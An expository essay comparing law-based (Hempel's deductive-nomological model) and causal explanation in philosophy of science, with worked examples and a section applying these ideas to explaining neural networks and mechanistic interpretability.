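# Explaining by laws and explaining by causes, in science and for neural networks

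## What laws, causes and explanations are

In the philosophy of science, an explanation is an answer to why something happened, or why something is generally so. Much of the debate is about whether the answer should contain general laws from which the thing follows or the causes that brought it about. For example, a water pipe bursts on a freezing night. One explanation uses a general law. Water expands by about 9% as it freezes, and a full pipe with its tap shut has no room for the extra volume. Another explanation traces the causes in order, as the engineer Foster Lyons does in *Understanding How Water Pipes Freeze*. The temperature falls, ice forms on the inner wall of the pipe and grows toward the centre, and the growing ice pushes the remaining liquid along the pipe until it meets the closed tap. Liquid water hardly compresses, so the pressure climbs far beyond the limit of a copper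 pipe, about 1,500 pounds per square inch, and the metal splits along its length.

Both explanations are true, but they are useful for different things. The fact that water expands when it freezes covers bottles and buckets as well as pipes. The sequence of steps shows where to look for the split, because pressure in the liquid water breaks the pipe, not ice pressing on the wall. The Geophysical Institute's *Where Pipes Freeze* describes experiments in which John Houk wrapped insulation around short sections of otherwise exposed pipe. The pipe always burst under the insulation, where the water froze last. Someone who knew only that water expands would probably have guessed the coldest stretch. But the sequence depends on general facts at nearly every step. For example, water barely compresses, and pressure stresses the wall of a tube twice as much around its circumference as along its length,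 which is why the split runs lengthwise. Without such facts, the sequence would list events in order but not explain why one led to the next.

An explanation that shows that a phenomenon follows from general laws or principles is called law-based, or nomological. One that traces the sequence of causes that led to the phenomenon is called a causal-chain explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the two as different kinds when they ask what sort of explanation researchers should seek for AI systems. Many philosophers would not separate them this way. Carl Hempel argued in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that to say one event caused another is to claim tacitly that some law connects events of those kinds, so a causal explanation is a law-based one with parts left unstated. David Lewis came close to the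 reverse view in *Causal Explanation*. He held that to explain an event is to give information about its causes, and that deriving the event from laws is one of many ways to do so.

Michael Scriven argued that a person can explain why an inkwell tipped over by saying that a knee hitting the desk caused it, without citing any law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel replied that the word "caused" implicitly refers to a law, and that without one the speaker has only said that one thing came after another. They disagree about whether the speaker must be committed to a law to have explained anything.

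### What there is to explain

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, call the statement of what one wants explained the explanandum, and the statements that explain it the explanans. In their deductive-nomological model, the explanandum must follow logically from an explanans containing at least one law. They stress that the explanandum is a sentence and not the phenomenon itself. This matters because people often ask for an explanation of a thing without settling which fact about it puzzles them. Hempel's example is the aurora borealis. A request to explain it is not definite until someone picks a fact about it, such as that it appears mostly in high northern latitudes or that it comes and goes.

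The same problem arises with the pipe. "Why did the hot-water pipe burst?" and "Why did the hot-water pipe burst rather than the cold one?" are different questions. Expansion is a fair answer to the first but not to the second, since the water in both pipes expands. The difference, according to Lyons, is that the cold line usually feeds a toilet, whose float valve lets a little water through when the pressure rises. Lewis treats "rather than" questions as requests for the part of the causal story that would have been missing if the alternative had occurred. Hempel warns that people sometimes use "why" to ask for evidence. A puddle on the kitchen floor is a good reason to believe that the pipe has burst, but it doesn't explain why the pipe burst.

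An explanandum may describe a single event, a regularity or a law. Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of an oar that looks bent to someone in a rowing boat. They explain this event by the law of refraction and the particular facts that the oar is straight and partly under water. If we then ask why the law of refraction holds, the explanandum is a law. Classical physicists explained that law by deriving it from the wave theory of light. Hempel grants that such an explanation does not cite causes. A law does not occur at a particular time, and no earlier event brought it about.

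Such derivations are often only approximate. Textbooks explain Galileo's law of free fall, according to which bodies falling near the Earth accelerate at a constant rate, by deriving it from Newton's theory. But as Hempel notes, Newton's theory strictly contradicts Galileo's law, because it implies that gravity grows very slightly stronger as a body approaches the ground. Newton's theory does imply that Galileo's law is almost exactly right over short falls, which also explains why the people who tested it found it correct.

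Regularities that are not themselves laws lie between these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* gives the example of the ocean tides, a dependable pattern that scientists never considered a law because it seemed to need a stronger ground. The bursting of pipes under their insulation is another example. Laws and standing conditions can together explain a regularity, but the causal approach can also help. Lewis observes that all struck matches light through much the same process (friction, small hot spots, the release of oxygen, local burning), and that describing what their histories share explains why struck matches light in general. So explaining a general fact does not necessarily require a law.

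### Laws and accidents

A law is a general statement that is true and that also holds in cases that could have arisen. The second half of the definition is there because of pairs like this one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Bas van Fraassen:

- No sphere made of gold is a mile wide.
- No sphere made of uranium is a mile wide.

The two sentences have the same form, and as far as anyone can tell both are true. But a mile-wide sphere of uranium could never exist, because uranium has a critical mass beyond which a nuclear chain reaction sets in. Nothing similar prevents a gold sphere of that size, though nobody has enough gold to make one. The statement about uranium is arguably a law, while the one about gold is an accidental generalization, meaning that it is true of everything that exists but doesn't limit what could have existed.

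Following Nelson Goodman, Hempel distinguishes laws from accidentally true generalizations by whether they support claims about what would have happened. Since gases expand when heated at constant pressure, the oxygen in a particular cylinder would have expanded if somebody had heated it that way. The statement that every member of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 is bald, even if true, gives no reason to think that another man would have been bald had he joined. It also fails to explain why any actual member is bald, whereas the gas law helps explain why a heated gas expanded. Hempel admits that neither observation yields a definition of a law, because claims about what would have happened are about as hard to analyse as laws are, and explanation is what laws were supposed to help define. Ruling out statements that mention particular objects would not work either, since Galileo's law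 mentions the Earth.

An accidental generalization can have an explanation, and be worth explaining, even if it does not help explain its own instances. For example, if there are no enormous gold spheres because the universe contains too little gold, their absence is not a coincidence, but it is still not a law.

Philosophers also disagree about what laws are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* describes the Regularity Theory, on which laws are statements that describe the uniformities in what happens, and the Necessitarian Theory, on which laws are principles that govern what happens. The disagreement matters for explanation because, if laws summarize everything that happens, the summary already includes last night's burst pipe, and some philosophers doubt that it can then explain the burst.

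Outside fundamental physics, few generalizations hold without exception. A ceteris paribus law ("other things being equal") holds only when nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) lists among its examples that a lack of vitamin C causes scurvy, and that increased demand raises a commodity's price when supply stays constant. "Full pipes burst when they freeze" is also such a law, and the toilet valve is what interferes. It is hard to specify what the clause excludes. Canfield and Lehrer (1961) imagined a thread carrying more weight than it can bear. It will break unless a magnet holds the weight up. One can add "and there is no magnet" to the law, but there will always be another way to save the thread. If the clause means "unless something prevents it", the law may amount only to the claim that the thread will break except when it doesn't.

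Some philosophers conclude that these statements are not laws, and that the sciences relying on them do not really explain. That seems hard to accept, given how much biology and medicine appear to explain. Others agree that the statements are not laws but deny that explanation needs laws. A third group counts them as laws of a less strict kind, because within limits they support claims about what would have happened had conditions been different. The last two groups may disagree partly about how to use the word "law".

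### Causes and causal histories

Philosophers disagree at least as much about causation, but we can say a good deal about causes without settling what causation is. Lewis gives the example of a car crash with several causes: the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Together these made the crash inevitable, or at least much more likely. Without any one of them, it would not have happened, or would have been far less likely. Lewis had his own theory of causation, built on this sort of dependence, but he says that his account of explanation does not rely on it.

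Each of those causes had causes too. The causal history of an event is the event together with all its causes, their causes, and so on back. Lewis compares it to a tree, though its branches can part as well as join. For example, something in the driver's childhood may lie behind both the drinking and the neglected tyre. There are always more links to find between any two stages. The blind corner and the oncoming car led to a swerve, the swerve on ice with a bald tyre led to a skid, and the drunk driver then braked, which made matters worse. All of that happened in the last second or so, but the full history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother.

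Talk of "the cause" is therefore selective. A police officer may name the driver's drinking and a mechanic the tyre, but they need not disagree about what happened, because they are interested in different parts of the same causal history.

Hempel and Oppenheim had also used the example of a car accident, explained by saying that the car turned over because a tyre blew out at high speed. They consider this explanation incomplete because it leaves out the relevant laws and most of the conditions, so nobody could have predicted the accident from it alone. Lewis would agree that there is more to tell, but he thinks this is true of every explanation. Even a flawless derivation from laws picks out one set of causes that was enough for the event and leaves out countless others. So for Lewis, people can have more or less of an explanation, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim have a standard for when one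 is complete.

### Neural networks and three questions about them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, which it processes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to each sum (a common one replaces negative sums with zero) and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the output. In a language model, the input represents a piece of text and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or word fragment that might come next.

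Training sets the network's weights, which usually start out random. It needs a measure of the network's error, called the loss, and a procedure for reducing it, usually some form of gradient descent. The procedure calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight $w$ becomes $w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ is a small number that scales the step.

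A toy network with a single weight $w$ shows the arithmetic. It multiplies its input by $w$, and the trainer wants the input 2 to give the output 6. The loss is the square of the error. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss is −16, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the weight rises to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ arbitrarily close to 3. Large language models learn on the same principle, but with billions of weights and enormous quantities of text.

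As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers can see every weight of a neural network, compute its output for any input, and change any number inside it. Biologists have nothing like that access to a cell. Yet researchers still often do not understand how the network does what it does. Part of the difficulty is that "why does it do that?" can mean at least three things.

Somebody may want to know why a language model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The explanandum, the thing to be explained, is that single event. The explanation takes the weights as given and describes what the network computed between the input and the output. If steps in a calculation count as causes, a printout of all the arithmetic would leave out none of the causes within the network, but it would enlighten almost nobody. Lewis lists giving listeners more than they can handle among the ways in which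 explaining can go badly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it, look for accounts that a person can follow.

Somebody else may want to know why the trained network has this structure. The weights are then part of what needs explaining, and the explanation has to come from the training data, the loss, the random starting point, and perhaps the order of the examples. In the pipe example, the equivalent question is why the plumber ran the pipe through an unheated wall. Someone could know exactly how the network gets from "France" to "Paris" without knowing why training produced that arrangement rather than a different one that might have given the same outputs.

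Or the question may be why networks in general behave in a certain way, such as why larger ones trained on more data tend to make smaller errors. Here the explanandum is a regularity, and everything said about gold and uranium applies to it. It could be a law, a ceteris paribus law, or an accident of how people currently build networks. Finding out would require knowing whether it would also hold for networks that nobody has built. Even a complete training history of one network cannot settle that, though the features that many such histories share might.

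## The case for explaining by laws

Hempel held that we understand why something happened when we see that, given the laws and the circumstances, it was to be expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* calls this idea nomic expectability. Hempel and Oppenheim use the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury first drops a little and then climbs fast. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and gives the mercury more room. It climbs once the mercury warms up too, because mercury expands much more than glass does. Anyone who had known this beforehand would have predicted the drop.

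This test is stricter than asking whether an account feels right. Hempel and Oppenheim borrow an example from Edgar Zilsel. If a town's people lose morale after long, heavy bombing, we find it natural, but we would find it just as natural if they had become defiant. An account that would have satisfied us either way doesn't explain why one happened rather than the other. Hempel and Oppenheim make a similar objection to biologists who explained life by a vital force. These biologists had no laws about the force, so nothing in particular followed from their account. Hempel and Oppenheim don't object to the force being invisible. A gravitational field is invisible too, but physicists have laws about how strong it is and how bodies move in it.

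### The deductive-nomological model

An explanation in the deductive-nomological (DN) model has this form:

$$
\begin{array}{l}
C_1, C_2, \dots, C_k \\
L_1, L_2, \dots, L_r \\
\hline
E
\end{array}
$$

The $C$s are statements of particular conditions, the $L$s are laws, and $E$ is the explanandum. Suppose we want to know why a flagpole's shadow is about 17.3 metres long. The conditions are that the pole is 10 metres high and stands upright on level ground, and that the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon. The law is that light travels in straight lines. The pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole therefore form a right-angled triangle, in which the pole's height divided by the shadow's length is tan 30°, or about 0.577. So the shadow is 10 / 0.577 ≈ 17.3 metres long.

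Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum must follow logically from the premises.
2. The premises must include at least one law, and the deduction must need it.
3. The premises must have empirical content, meaning that observation or experiment could in principle test them.
4. The premises must be true.

The second condition rules out laws that the deduction doesn't need. From the law of gravitation and the statement "Mary is blonde and blue-eyed" we can validly deduce that Mary is blonde, but the statement entails this without the law. The third condition is strictly redundant, because premises that entail an observable fact are testable to that extent. Hempel and Oppenheim included it anyway to exclude accounts like the one about vital forces.

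For the fourth condition, they considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises. But then an account could be a correct explanation at one time and stop being correct when new evidence came in. They thought it more natural to say that such an account had never been correct, although people once had good reason to accept it.

### Prediction and probability

The argument about the flagpole would be the same if nobody had measured the shadow yet. Hempel and Oppenheim conclude that explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ only in whether people already know that $E$ is true when they put the premises together. For them, an explanation is fully adequate only if its premises could have been used to predict the phenomenon, had someone considered them in time. They think explanations are worth having because people who can predict events can also control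 some of them.

The claim is that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. Hempel later defended the first part and left the second open.

Many laws give only probabilities. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, therefore distinguished a second, inductive mode of explanation. Suppose 95% of patients with a certain infection recover within a week if they take a certain drug. Jones had the infection, took the drug and recovered within a week. The premises don't entail his recovery, but they make it highly probable. In this inductive-statistical model, the probability has to be high because the purpose is still to show that the event was to be expected.

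Adding a true premise to a statistical argument can make its conclusion improbable, which cannot happen with a valid deduction. If Jones was infected with a resistant strain, from which only 5% of patients recover in a week, then an equally good argument with true premises makes his recovery very improbable. Hempel therefore required a statistical explanation to use all the relevant information people have about the case. But whether the explanation is good then depends on what people know at the time, which is close to what he and Oppenheim had refused to accept for deductive explanations.

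### Laws in history

Hempel had first applied the model to history, in *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), where he argued that general laws have much the same function in history as in natural science. Many people thought that historians describe particular events and have no use for laws. Hempel granted only that this describes what interests some historians.

Hempel and Oppenheim argue that laws can explain historical events even though each happens only once. Every event in physics also happens only once, if we count all its details, but a law requires only that certain characteristics recur. For example, no two cases of friction are exactly alike, but all of them produce heat. Others had argued that what a person does depends on that person's whole past. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that the response of a magnet can also depend on its past, and physicists have found laws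 for that.

Their own example is from the autumn of 1946, when cotton prices fell so sharply that the exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers blamed a large speculator in New Orleans who had begun to sell his holdings, after which smaller speculators panicked and sold too. The story mentions no law, but it relies on one about supply and demand and on others about how people act when they stand to lose money. An explanation by laws can also include the speculator's fears, because his beliefs and desires existed before he sold and can be listed among the conditions.

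They give a similar account of why northern France had many words for "bee" and the south essentially one. The northern word, from the Latin *apis*, shrank to a single syllable that was easy to mishear, so speakers replaced it with other words. The southern word, from the longer *apicula*, stayed clear enough to use and eventually entered standard French as *abeille*. The implied generalization is that languages tend to lose very short words that cause confusion.

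Hempel and Oppenheim admit that nobody can yet state such laws precisely, so these explanations are incomplete. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) describes the debate that followed as "several fruitless decades". Scriven's objection about the inkwell applies here too, since historians seem to explain events without stating any laws. Hempel argued that a historian can give part of an explanation without being able to state all of it. This is convincing for a lump of sugar that vanishes in hot tea, because anyone could supply the missing law, but less so for the cotton crash, where we have to trust that suitable laws exist.

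### Five counterexamples

The best-known objections to Hempel are five small invented cases. In four, an argument seems to meet his conditions but doesn't explain its conclusion, and the fifth seems to be an explanation that doesn't meet them.

Sylvain Bromberger raised the problem that the flagpole illustrates. Suppose we measure the shadow and want to find the height of the pole. The same law and triangle give 17.3 × 0.577 ≈ 10 metres. This deduction is as good as the original, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is 10 metres high.

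Requiring the conditions to come earlier than what they explain is not enough to solve the problem. It excludes the second deduction, since light passes the top of the pole slightly before it reaches the ground, but we can still deduce from the shadow now that the pole will be 10 metres high in a minute. Bas van Fraassen replied that a shadow sometimes does explain a height, for example if the builder of a tower wanted a shadow of that length. Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), answers that the builder's plans explain the tower's height, and the length of the shadow only tells us something about the plans.

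Kitcher's own reply seems the best available. We explain the sizes of towers, mountains and animals by how they formed and what has happened to them since. Someone who explained sizes by shadows could not explain the size of an object in the dark. Someone who used both methods would be using an extra kind of argument that yields no new conclusions. So the deduction from the shadow is valid, but it does not belong in the most economical system of explanations. Accepting this reply means giving up Hempel's assumption that we can judge an explanation on its own.

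The second case is a barometer whose reading drops sharply shortly before a storm. We can predict the storm from the reading, but the reading doesn't explain it, because a fall in air pressure caused both. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, thinks such cases show conclusively that understanding something differs from having grounds to expect it. Another of his examples is Koplik spots, the small spots in the mouth that appear before the measles rash.

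Hempel suggested that the generalization about the spots may not be a law, because a small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the disease. Similarly, the generalization about the barometer may not be a law, because pushing the needle down doesn't start a storm. But if we restricted that generalization to working barometers that nobody has interfered with, it would be much more reliable and still wouldn't explain storms. It is also hard to see how we could know what pushing the needle would do without already knowing what causes what. According to Friedman, Hempel accepted these counterexamples and would have conceded that the DN conditions are at best necessary, not sufficient, for explaining an event.

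In the third case, which Henry Kyburg invented, a magician casts a spell on table salt and puts it in water, where it dissolves. All hexed salt dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample would, but the spell didn't cause it to dissolve. The natural reply is to drop any condition the deduction doesn't need. Salt dissolves whether or not it is hexed, and the chemistry of salt and water covers both cases. Kitcher considers a harder version, in which the premise is only that the salt is hexable. Since all salt is hexable, that premise doesn't narrow the range of cases. He would still drop it, because it adds nothing to any argument in which it appears.

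In a similar example from Wesley Salmon, a man named Jones regularly takes his wife's birth-control pills and does not become pregnant. If the law is that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, we can leave out the pills. But suppose for simplicity that the pills never fail. Then it is also true that nobody who takes them becomes pregnant, and we can deduce from this that Jones won't, without mentioning that he is a man. This deduction has no unnecessary premise. A defender of explaining by laws can reply that the generalization combines two facts with separate grounds, that the pills prevent pregnancy in people who could otherwise conceive and that nobody else conceives with or without them. Only the second applies to Jones. That reply seems right, but it requires looking at why the law holds as well as whether it does.

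In the fifth case, from Scriven, a mayor develops paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis get. He had untreated syphilis, and it seems natural to say that this explains his paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so his syphilis did not make it probable. The case counts against the inductive-statistical model and against the claim that every adequate explanation could have been a prediction.

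Kitcher replies that the answer depends on whom we are comparing the mayor with. Syphilis explains well why he, rather than one of his healthy neighbours, got paresis. Given that somebody in town got paresis and that only he had syphilis, it follows deductively that it was him. But we can't yet explain why he, rather than some other person with syphilis, got paresis. There may be another factor that he had and the others lacked, and a doctor who found it could complete the deduction.

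But there may be no further factor. Kitcher compares this possibility with electrons that meet a barrier, each with a 90% chance of bouncing back and a 10% chance of passing through. According to quantum mechanics, nothing distinguishes the electrons that pass through from those that don't. He concludes that we cannot explain why a particular electron passed through, or why another bounced back, even though bouncing back was likely. We can only explain why the chances are what they are. This preserves the idea that explaining is deducing, but we would have to give up the inductive-statistical model, because a high probability would then be at most a sign that a full deduction exists.

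The reply is hard to accept in some cases. Salmon imagined a soldier, Herman, who died of cancer after serving near atomic tests. Suppose the tests had raised his chance of getting this cancer from 0.0001 to 0.02, and nothing else distinguished him from comrades who stayed healthy. Kitcher has to say that the tests explain why Herman's risk was 200 times higher, but not why he got cancer. He thinks the government would still be partly responsible for the death. Many people would probably say the tests also explain the cancer.

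### Explaining laws by other laws

The law-based view should be strongest when what is being explained is itself a law, since explanations of laws do not cite causes. But Hempel and Oppenheim restricted their precise definition to single events, because they could not say when one law explains another. For example, Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume. If we join them into one statement, Kepler's laws follow from it. This explains nothing, because it derives Kepler's laws from themselves, whereas deriving them from Newton's laws does explain them.

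It is tempting to say that Newton's laws are more general. But the statement that joins Kepler's and Boyle's laws is also more general than Kepler's laws, since it covers gases as well as planets. Hempel and Oppenheim needed a way to tell real generality from two laws written side by side, and they called this an open problem. Andrés Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, thinks that the situation is no better today. (He also denies that the DN model can explain the outputs of neural networks.)

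Friedman proposed a solution based on unification. Physicists once had to accept two separate facts about gases: that they obey the Boyle-Charles law, which relates their pressure, volume and temperature, and Graham's law, which describes how fast they spread. Both laws follow, at least approximately, from the assumption that gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. The laws of mechanics also yield Kepler's laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies. If physicists could derive only the Boyle-Charles law this way, Friedman says, they would merely have replaced one brute fact with another. They understand more because they must accept fewer independent facts without explanation. Salmon (1990), whose own theory was causal, thought Friedman was probably the first to work this idea out in detail.

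To make it precise, Friedman needed a way to count laws. He counts two laws as independently acceptable if there could be enough evidence for one that would not also be enough for the other. A law is atomic if we cannot split it into parts that are each acceptable independently of the whole. The size of a set of laws is then the smallest number of atomic laws that together say the same thing as the set. A law $S$ explains another law if two things are true:

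- The other law is one of the consequences of $S$ that are acceptable independently of $S$.
- Adding $S$ to the set of all those consequences makes the set smaller in this sense.

This deals with the example of Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, because combining them into one statement does not reduce the number of separate things we have to accept.

Kitcher found a serious difficulty with the definition. Suppose $S$ consists of two parts that are each acceptable independently of it. Both parts are then already in the set of its consequences, and together they entail $S$. So adding $S$ changes nothing, and $S$ cannot explain anything as a whole. Friedman lets a law explain through one of its parts, but to derive Kepler's laws we need both the laws of motion and the law of gravitation, and there seems to be separate evidence for each. If so, the definition excludes one of his own best examples.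 *Explanation = Unification?* (2022) argues that a change to Friedman's account can meet Kitcher's objection, but that Friedman's use of independent acceptability faces other serious problems.

### Kitcher's argument patterns

*Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) describes unification as an unofficial view that the logical empiricists, Hempel's school, had sometimes suggested alongside their official one. Kitcher counts patterns of argument rather than laws. A pattern is an argument with blanks, together with instructions for filling them in and a note of which lines follow from which.

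In Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity, for example, one version of a gene, $A$, is dominant over another, $a$, so plants with $AA$ or $Aa$ have one trait and plants with $aa$ have another. Each parent passes on one of its two copies, each with probability 1/2. If both parents are $Aa$, the expected proportions among their offspring are 1/4 $AA$, 1/2 $Aa$ and 1/4 $aa$, so three quarters should have the first trait. The same argument applies to red and white flowers, or to any other pair of traits that a single gene controls in this way.

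On Kitcher's theory, an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to the set of arguments that best unifies what scientists believe. The best set derives as many conclusions as possible from as few argument patterns as possible. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning they restrict what can fill their blanks. Without that requirement, a single pattern such as "$P$, therefore $P$" would cover everything.

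Laws matter less on this theory than they did for Hempel. Later geneticists found that genes on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together, and that some genes are passed to more than half of the offspring. They replaced Mendel's general rules with blanks in the pattern, which they filled in differently for different genes. According to Kitcher, hardly any general law about how genes are inherited survived, but the pattern covered more cases. So biologists could explain by deriving many results in the same way, even when the laws had exceptions.

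Kitcher admits that he has no general rule for weighing few patterns against strict ones. His answer to the flagpole problem also needs an extra restriction. A tower in the dark is disposed to cast a shadow of a certain length if somebody lights it, and we could deduce its height from that. A sheet of clear glass would cast a shadow if somebody painted it, and the lining of an embryo's gut would if somebody unrolled it. With enough such dispositions, we might be able to deduce the size of everything with a single pattern based on shadows. Kitcher rules out this pattern because it groups properties that have little in common. That seems reasonable, but his answer now depends on judging which properties belong together, and we can't do that by counting patterns.

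Barnes (1992) argues that the theory cannot account for the direction of explanation at all. Eclipses show why this objection is serious. Astronomers can calculate next year's eclipses from the present positions and motions of the Earth, moon and sun, and they can calculate last year's by the same laws. The two calculations are equally strict and cover about equally many cases, but the present positions help explain next year's eclipses and not last year's. Kitcher could drop one of the two patterns of calculation as redundant, but unification gives no reason to drop the backward one rather than the forward one.

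Most people would say the backward calculation fails to explain because the present did not cause the past. Kitcher cannot start there, because he thinks our ideas about what causes what come from our explanations. On his view, we learn as children which things depend on which, and what we learn results from earlier generations' attempts to unify what they knew.

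## The case for explaining by causes

Philosophers who base explanation on causes can accept the everyday answer about the eclipses. The same answer applies to the shadow and the barometer, since neither caused what we can deduce from it.

Scriven's ink bottle example suggests that causes may also be enough. You reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the edge of the table, and a bottle of ink tips over and ruins the carpet. If someone asks what happened to the carpet, saying that you knocked over the ink seems to explain it completely. Scriven argued that a caveman could have given this explanation with the same certainty, so it can't depend on the laws of physics. You also couldn't supply a suitable law. "A hard enough knock spills the ink" is true only because "hard enough" means hard enough to spill the ink.

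On Hempel's view you are still implying a law, and you leave it out only because everyone knows roughly how bottles behave. People ask about the particular facts because they don't know them. The cause could have been a knee, a cat or a curtain. Hempel also doubts that the caveman could be so certain. If the caveman assumes that any opaque liquid stains any cloth, he will wrongly expect mercury to stain a rug.

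Hempel thinks that whether a law is missing depends on what exactly you are explaining. If you are explaining why ink ran out of an open bottle lying on its side, some elementary laws about fluids may be enough. If you are explaining the size and shape of the stain, nobody knows laws that would yield them, but your knee doesn't explain them either. This is a good reply to the complaint that no law is precise enough, but it doesn't show that you were claiming anything about laws when you mentioned your knee.

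Hempel thought nobody had made clear what it means for one event to cause another. Salmon tried to give causation a physical meaning.

### Salmon's processes and interactions

In a 1978 address, Salmon compared Hempel's conception of explanation as inference with Scriven's causal conception and tried to show what makes each attractive. His own causal theory, set out in a 1984 book, is about processes that carry causal influence and interactions that change those processes.

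A process is anything that keeps roughly the same character over a stretch of time, such as a flying ball, a pulse of light or a stone lying on the ground. But some things that look like processes carry no influence. When a spotlight turns at the centre of a large round building, a white spot moves around the wall. If you hold red glass against the wall, the spot turns red there but is white again once it moves on. If you hold the glass in the beam instead, the light that passes through it stays red all the way to the wall. Salmon calls such a change a mark. A causal process can transmit a mark, meaning that a single change at one point persists at later points without further intervention. The spot can't, so Salmon calls it a pseudo-process. In a big enough building, the spot could travel faster than light, but nobody could use it to send anything from one part of the wall to another.

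An interaction happens where two processes meet and both change in ways that last. Two billiard balls that collide leave with new speeds and directions. Two beams of light that cross usually carry on as before, so they meet without interacting. On Salmon's theory, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. For example, the bottle tipped over because your leg hit the table and the jolt passed through the wood to the bottle.

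The definition of a mark faced a counterexample. Suppose someone covers the lamp with red glass just as the spot turns red at the wall. The spot then stays red, so it seems to have transmitted the mark. Salmon had to add the condition that the spot would have stayed white without the glass at the wall. Here the glass on the lamp would have turned it red anyway, so the spot still doesn't count as a causal process. But the new condition is a claim about what would have happened, and Salmon had hoped to describe causation without such claims.

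Phil Dowe's later version avoids them by using conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same unless some passes in or out. For Dowe, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and an interaction is an exchange of such a quantity where two of these paths meet. For example, a billiard ball of 0.17 kilograms moving at 2 metres per second has a momentum of 0.34 kg m/s. If it hits an equal ball head-on, it almost stops, and nearly all of that momentum passes to the other ball. The spot on the wall has no momentum to pass on, because the light at each place comes separately from the lamp. Salmon also adopted conserved quantities, though he and Dowe still differed in important ways.

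*Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (Hitchcock, 1995) raised a problem for both versions. A pool player chalks the cue and strikes the cue ball, which knocks another ball into a pocket. A little chalk passes from the cue to the cue ball and then to the other ball. The chalk is a mark that the balls transmit, and it also has energy and momentum. It therefore travels through the same processes and interactions as the force of the shot, but it has nothing to do with why the ball went into the pocket. This is awkward for Salmon, who had turned to causes partly to exclude irrelevant facts like the birth-control pills.

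Hitchcock saw some hope in Salmon's view that scientists explain in two stages, first finding the factors that make a statistical difference and then looking for the processes behind them. But then the first stage excludes the chalk without any help from the physical theory of causation. The theory also has difficulty with things that didn't happen. A plant may die because nobody watered it, but no process runs from the missing water to the plant.

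### Causal histories and ideal texts

We would naturally say that the ball would have gone in without the chalk. Lewis builds his theory of causation on this kind of dependence, in which one event would not have happened without another. But suppose a cat was about to push the bottle over when your knee hit the table and frightened it away. The ink would have spilled even if your knee had missed the table. Lewis can still count your knee as a cause, because he requires only that a chain of dependences link the two events. The spill depended on the table's lurch, since the cat had already fled, and the lurch depended on your knee.

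Lewis counts many kinds of information about an event's causal history as explanation. We may name a cause, trace a chain of causes, or say only that the history contains some process of a certain kind. We may also say what the history doesn't contain. If someone asks why a CIA agent was in the room when a foreign leader dropped dead, the answer "coincidence" is informative because it rules out a plot. Even the notoriously empty explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue" rules out one possibility, that opium is inert and the merchants secretly give their customers a real sedative.

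Hempel had compared a causal statement that leaves its conditions and laws vague to a note saying that a treasure is buried somewhere. Lewis replies that explanatory information is more like treasure that a shipwreck has scattered over the seabed. Nobody will ever find all of it, but each coin is worth having and is a clue to where others lie. He adds that our ancestors may hardly ever have got a law exactly right. By Hempel's standard they would then have had almost no explanations, although they knew a great deal about what caused what. This seems a strong argument against requiring every explanation to be a complete deduction.

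Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, starts from explanation by laws and reaches a similar view. He imagines an ideal explanatory text for each event, which would cover every link in the causal network that led to the event. For each link, it would contain a deduction from laws, a derivation of those laws from deeper theory, and a full description of the mechanisms. The text might be infinitely long, and nobody tries to write one, but scientists want to be able to fill in any part of it.

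For Railton, an explanation is good to the extent that it gives correct information about the "ideal explanatory text", the full account of why something happened, including the laws involved. If we say that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock next to it contains uranium, we give a central part of that text without stating a law or implying that there is one. "You knocked over the ink" explains a stain in the same way. So Railton can agree with Hempel that scientists look for laws and with Scriven that people can explain things without them.

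Railton's account also covers chance events. Suppose a healthy milkweed plant has a probability of 0.9999 of surviving the next day, and a dose of herbicide lowers this to 0.05. One sprayed plant survives the day. Hempel's inductive-statistical model can't explain this, because survival was improbable. Railton explains it by deducing from laws that the plant had a 0.05 chance of surviving, and adding that, by chance, it did. The spraying is part of the explanation even though it made survival less likely. Railton thinks calling the spraying a cause of the survival would be strained, so he doesn't regard all explanations of chance events as causal.

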